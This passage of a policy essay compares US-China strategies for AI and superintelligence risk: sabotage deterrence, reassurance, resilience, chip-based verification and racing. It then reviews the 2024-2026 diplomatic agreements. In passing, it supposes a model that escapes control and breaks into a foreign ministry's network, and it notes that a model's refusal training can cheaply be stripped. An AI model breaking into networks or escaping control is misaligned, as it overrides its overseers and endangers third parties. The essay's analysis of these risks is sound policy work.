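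It would be dangerous for one country to follow MAIM while its rival followed a strategy of retaliation. Suppose China believed that sabotaging an American project was a normal way to keep the peace, while the United States had publicly promised severe retaliation for any sabotage. Each government would see its own threat as defensive, but Chinese sabotage would trigger American retaliation.

### Promising restraint

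Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. No country would gain complete control in a single moment, so he thinks the greater danger is a series of specific threats, such as an AI-designed disease or a cyberattack on a power grid. The United States and China could not remove these threats by bombing each other's data centres.

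His strategy has four elements:

- Formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes, backed by openness and by cooperation on shared dangers such as terrorism.
- Better intelligence about rivals' progress, misuse of AI and loss of control.
- Enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
- Protection for AI facilities and for society as a whole, from stronger computer security to plans for working through a disaster. Mazarr considers this element the most important.

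All this depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. If automated AI research produced a sudden jump, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Mazarr admits that leaders who expected such a jump might act dangerously even if they were wrong. But he argues that neither government seems to think this way so far, and that strong protection would help absorb the shock if progress were faster than he expects.

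*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the harder case, in which one country does pull far ahead. It asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A fine for breaking the promise might look enormous today but mean little to a country that AI had made many times richer. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they had so much power.

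In their model, a rival must decide whether to attack a leading state without knowing whether that state is restrained or aggressive. Suppose the rival would lose 20 units from a preventive war and 100 from being dominated. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20%.

Suppose an aggressive leading state would gain 50 by dominating its rival but lose only 10 in reputation by breaking a public promise. It will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. The promise is reliable only if the state would lose at least 50 by breaking it. Spending money in advance doesn't prove the state's good intentions, because an aggressive state would also gladly pay to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

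Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could start on soon:

- Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave.
- Appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- Reduce the secrecy around new weapons that AI helps to design.
- Give Congress more say over first strikes, including covert ones.

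None of these would be enough alone. A model may ignore its instructions, and a president may ignore Congress. Publishing new rules for AI-designed weapons could even alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest therefore also consider more drastic mechanisms:

- Escrow. The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. If it breaks its promise, that country seizes or destroys them.
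- Active shields. The United States builds weapons that cannot take part in a first strike, such as a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace.
- Automatic degradation. If the United States launches a first strike, a mechanism cuts the power to its own military data centres.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that an aggressive United States might recapture its chips while attacking its rival, or secretly build weapons without the restrictions. They also note that a rival might fake evidence of an American first strike to switch off American data centres. AI systems with a permanent rule against helping to dominate other countries would have to pass it on to their successors, and people might then be unable to correct the rule if it was badly written. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the drastic mechanisms today.

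Their best argument is that partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose China thinks there is a 70% chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would get it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. Multiplied together, these give a 29% chance of domination, enough to provoke an attack in the example above. If American restraint reduced the 60% to 40%, the total would fall just below 20%, and China would wait. The United States would also have to keep its promise only until China caught up.

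Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. Patell and Guest have the stronger argument if leaders are uncertain, as they probably will be. But restraint would not reassure a government that mainly feared Americans would lose control of their own AI.

### Riding out the transition

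Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply lessons from the Cold War to AI. A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. They see the main danger as an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

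Spreading an AI programme across protected data centres is mainly denial through defence. If a rival has an 80% chance of disabling any one data centre, it has the same chance of stopping a programme that relies on a single site, but only a 33% chance of stopping one that can continue from any of five. The benefit would be smaller if all five shared a power supply or a software flaw. Mueller warns that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, and that private companies may resist paying for protection that makes them less efficient.

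The strategy also assumes that defences can keep up with AI-enabled weapons. If a rival's AI improved very quickly, plans made a year earlier might be useless. Frelinger and Mueller answer that avoiding disaster and keeping options open make sense whatever course AI takes. That is an advantage over both MAIM and Mazarr's plan, which each rely more on a particular view of how superintelligence will arrive.

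Resilience could also make governments less afraid of coming second in AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI competition as a marathon as well as a sprint, in which a country's gains depend partly on how well it avoids accidents and misuse. According to RAND's summary, in plausible middle scenarios even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the sprint pull ahead later. A government that believed this would have less reason to race or attack.

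China might see American resilience as a threat, though Mueller thinks most protective measures give a country little new offensive power. Spare data centres are an exception, because a country could use them in peacetime to train larger models. Supporters of MAIM would also object that if nobody can sabotage a country's AI project, that country is free to use it to seek dominance.

### Agreed limits and verification

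Countries could instead agree on limits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about this in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because a country can easily disguise military AI as civilian, and inspections close enough to catch cheating would reveal secrets. For example, an inspector checking whether a drone's software can select human targets might also learn how to jam the drone.

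Vaynman and Volpe think governments can partly escape this problem by making military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or follow special safety procedures. Vaynman and Volpe propose "AI cartels" rather than a global treaty. In these cartels, the leading states and companies would agree on common standards for AI in weapons. Companies might join to get higher prices, access to profitable markets or help from governments. States would benefit from seeing each other's military AI more clearly, which would give them less reason to suspect a trick.

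The cartel is a more realistic idea than a treaty covering all AI, but it would not remove much of the danger of a power shift. A company could train a very capable model for ordinary customers, follow every rule on weapons, and still give its country a large military advantage when the army bought access. Members would also have an incentive to cheat, as in any cartel, and the most important potential members are the United States and China. Supporters can answer that limits on weapons would reduce accidents and misunderstandings even if they did not end the race.

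In the same collection, Brundage is more optimistic about checking the most advanced systems, though not the many smaller ones. A chip can perform only a limited number of calculations a second. If inspectors know where the best chips are and what most of them are doing, they can estimate the "dark compute", his term for the computing power left for a secret project.

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and a country has a million chips. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, a secret run on the other 50,000 would take six months, so inspectors would have six months to notice it. But if better algorithms halved the computing power required, the secret run would take only three months. A limit on computing power therefore has to tighten as algorithms improve.

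Verification requires more than counting chips. Patell and Guest note that a rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see are safe and that no others are hidden. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had altered a model after its approval, since anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Special hardware could help by confirming that a system was unchanged while keeping its workings secret, but one family of such devices might still take several years to develop.

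Negotiators need to start this work before they have a treaty to sign. Brundage points out that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for AI safety researchers and arms control specialists to work together formally, and for governments to agree on how to communicate about AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

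An agreement would also need rewards and penalties. Brundage suggests giving compliant countries early access to some of the benefits of AI. If a country broke the rules, others could cut off its supply of advanced chips, impose tariffs, or switch off its chips remotely. He would keep military threats for extreme cases, after a country had violated clear safety standards. This is the main difference from MAIM, under which countries could turn to sabotage without any agreed rules. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. They may be right that fear helps to start negotiations, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, but fear of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide their projects from inspectors.

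### Keeping a lasting lead

Some people think the United States and its allies would be safest if they raced to stay well ahead. The best argument is that someone may gain a lasting lead whatever governments agree to. If AI that improves itself can make a small lead permanent, and inspectors cannot rule out a secret project, a country that holds back may let its rival gain a permanent lead. Many Americans fear that the Chinese government would use such a lead to make its rule impossible to resist. A large American lead might also deter China and leave time for work on safety.

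The argument is much stronger if a lead lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and suggests that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that make a lead last. Suppose the leader widens the gap by 30% a year by reinvesting its gains, but its rival then closes 40% of the gap by copying and stealing. The gap shrinks by 22% a year. If better security meant the rival could close only 10%, the gap would grow by 17% a year. Winning the race therefore depends on security as well as speed. But a lead that looks permanent also gives a rival more reason to attack early.

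*The Hopium Wars*, an online essay, makes a different objection to the idea that an "entente" of Western countries should race for AGI. It calls this a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides could lose everything if either built AGI, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. Supporters of a Western lead can reply that China might build AGI anyway, and that a careful leader could pause to solve the control problem, though a lead of months would leave little time for that.

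Racing would be less dangerous if combined with the other strategies. According to IAPS, someone who preferred racing to MAIM might recommend that the United States protect its data centres early (denial), promise severe retaliation for sabotage (punishment) and try to convince China that Washington does not plan to crush it (reassurance). Reassurance would be the hardest, because, as Mueller warns, foreign governments tend to believe actions over words, and they would notice the United States racing hard.

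### Which measures fit together

Governments can combine some parts of these strategies, but not all. A country cannot hide its data centres to protect them and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing its AI to reduce suspicion may make the rival better at attacking. A government that prepared for sabotage while promising restraint would probably lose the benefit of the promise.

A few measures fit almost every strategy. Better ways to trace attacks would make threats of retaliation more believable and reduce the chance of blaming the wrong country. Research on verification would help states avoid false alarms under MAIM and reach agreements under the other strategies. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, though companies looking for investors have an incentive to do so. A government unsure how quickly AI will develop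 could take all of these measures now, without first choosing between sabotage and restraint.

| Strategy | Main method | Expected cause of war | Weakest premise | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Denial by sabotage | Fear that one state will gain superintelligence alone | States can recognise a dangerous project and sabotage it without starting a war | The temptation to attack exists anyway, and agreed steps make it safer |
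| Retaliation | Punishment | A belief that attacking AI facilities will be cheap | The victim can identify the attacker and will carry out its threat | Large attacks are hard to hide, and small ones do limited damage |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Reassurance and defence | Misplaced fear of a sudden power shift | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | Protection helps even if progress is fast |
| Demonstrated restraint | Reassurance | Fear of what the leader will do with its power | A promise can bind a state that no longer needs others | Partial reassurance may be enough |
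| AGI Rideout | Denial by defence | A panicked race and vulnerable AI facilities | Defences can keep up with AI-enabled attacks | Resilience is useful whatever course AI takes |
| Agreed limits | Reassurance, with penalties for cheating | Suspicion and uncontrolled competition | Inspectors can find cheating without exposing secrets | Governments can make military AI easier to recognise and track the best chips |
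| A lasting lead | Superior strength | A close race, or a rival that pulls ahead | The lead will last, and rivals will not attack before it is secure | Rivals will race anyway, and a lead buys time for safety |

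## What governments have agreed so far

Diplomacy gives some evidence of how governments are willing to respond to AI. Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit what either can build.

### From Lima to Beijing

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May for a first round of talks on AI, but announced no second round.

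The Lima statement is a single sentence about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It rules out a computer that launches missiles by itself, like the one in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment. But a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would not have broken it. Neither government offered the other a way to check its compliance. They could agree partly because they gave up little, since neither was known to want a machine to make this decision.

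Donald Trump discussed the subject with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. This is the kind of shared interest that James Fearon expected the two governments to find. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and thought this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. A government that believes this won't want to slow its AI development, even though it will be happy to talk.

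### What the two governments published in September

The AI talks between the US and China grew out of trade negotiations. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

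Washington and Beijing published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are almost the same, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "superintelligence". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This is harmless while both governments mean the same thing by it. But a later American president could take the word in its ordinary sense and argue that the channel covers only systems far more capable than people, and not a malfunctioning drone.

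More seriously, neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also leaves unclear what notice each side would give the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that proposal, each government would decide for itself what counts as a threat.

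EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials had also not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). So the channel was probably not yet working two months after the leaders announced it.

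Some people on the Chinese side saw the same gaps. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. The two countries would first have to agree on a definition of "major risk", then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if a government failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to deal with specifics in November.

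### Did the November exchange take place?

By 5 December there was no public confirmation that the US-China AI dialogue had met. Asked on 8 October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no date and told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next session as due that month.

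Officials may have met in private, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. A delay of a few weeks would also be normal in diplomacy. But a promise to meet is one of the easiest to keep, and outsiders could not tell whether the governments had kept it.

In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. This would go well beyond Bessent's plan for an exchange of best practices, which lets each country ignore whatever it hears. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

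### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

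A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, too fast for an officer to approve each shot. The first rule would forbid this, while the second would probably allow it. The second might also allow an automatic response to a cyberattack, which Erskine and Miller identified as a way AI could start an unplanned war.

"Involved" is also a weak standard. If a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, as David Petraeus believes, that attack would have satisfied either rule. A commander could also satisfy them by approving 1,000 targets in a day with a few seconds' thought about each.

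Bessent's account is the main evidence for the agreement. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry described no specific mechanism, so its version is consistent with Bessent's but much vaguer. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but the two governments have recorded it less clearly.

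Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi the same day in issuing a "Declaration toward Peace". The three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

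Such pledges are unlikely to achieve much on their own. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council made the same pledge about nuclear war in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

None of the agreements since 2024 is a treaty, and none includes inspections:

| Commitment | Written record | Still unsettled | What a rival can check |
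|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Separate summaries by both governments | Whether it limits AI in warning systems or as an adviser | Nothing |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Separate texts by both governments | Agenda and timetable | Whether meetings happen |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Separate texts by both governments | What to report, how fast and to whom | Whether the line works, but not whether the other side reports everything |
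| Human involvement in major military decisions (November 2026) | No joint text | The meaning of "major" and "involved" | Nothing |
| Nuclear-risk dialogue with Russia (November 2026) | Joint declaration | Date, venue and agenda | Whether meetings happen |

### Where the two governments still disagree

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to play the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Both governments accept bilateral talks partly because they avoid the dispute over global governance.

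The trade and technology disputes are also unresolved. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The leaders will probably leave any decision on extending it, or on finalising planned tariff cuts, to their fourth meeting of the year, in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy under licence.

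These disputes could damage the AI talks, which began inside the trade negotiations and still rely on Bessent, who also handles trade. China has let a separate dispute stop talks before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But when Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the leaders met anyway. That is modest evidence that both sides want to keep talking about AI while they compete over it.

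### Efforts beyond Washington and Beijing

Other governments have promised a little more. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. The Call may still help the American–Chinese channel, because companies will usually be the first to know that one of their models has broken into a network.

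On 23 November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to go much further and develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). China will probably find this easier to accept than the United States, given what Trump said four days earlier.

One company has accepted a limit that neither great power has. Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and six weeks is about a fifth of that gap. But Anthropic's competitors can keep training in the meantime, and its own smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, the group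 behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay shows that a leading developer can choose to give up some time, but that it achieves little by doing so alone.

### Which routes to war the agreements affect

The agreements do most to prevent wars that nobody wants. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, a prompt warning from Washington could reach Beijing before anyone there had decided that the intrusion was an attack. But the American government would have to know about the intrusion and be willing to admit it. It might hesitate to tell its main rival that an American company had lost control of a model, especially if the details revealed what the model could do.

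The channel could also help after an attack of unknown origin, depending on what the governments share. Suppose American analysts think there is a 67% chance that China ordered an attack. A denial would barely change that estimate. But if an innocent China would hand over convincing computer records 80% of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 20% of the time, receiving such records would lower the estimate to 34%. Rules about what each side must share may matter more than the channel itself.

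Military crisis communications could help in a wider range of cases, including a collision near Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI, but only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The Cold War hotline worked partly because both governments were willing to use it in a crisis.

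The Lima and Shenzhen agreements set a useful norm against letting a machine start a war by itself, but they do little about bad advice from AI. They would not have stopped the American military from planning to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026, because people made that mistake with the help of a language model. If the three governments ever hold the nuclear-risk dialogue, it would be a natural place to discuss whether AI could expose hidden missiles and submarines.

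The agreements barely address the fear of a lasting shift in power. In the bargaining example, State A attacks because it expects to be much weaker next year and cannot rely on State B's promises. An alert channel doesn't change either of those reasons. Easing A's fear would require some limit on how fast B pulls ahead or a believable guarantee about what B would do afterwards, and the United States and China have announced neither.

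Frequent meetings between leaders may help a little even here. Burdette and Demelash list a belief that conflict is coming anyway among the conditions for preventive attack, and leaders who meet four times in a year may be less likely to hold it. But Trump's reassurance to Xi in Shenzhen, that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", covers only their time in power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a lead in AI could last longer.

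Neither government has yet accepted a limit that hurts its own position and that its rival can check. Such a limit would be the strongest evidence against the view that competition leaves governments no choice. The agreements so far show only that two competitors will accept measures that don't change their relative strength. The 1963 hotline was also such a measure, and it came nine years before the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences.
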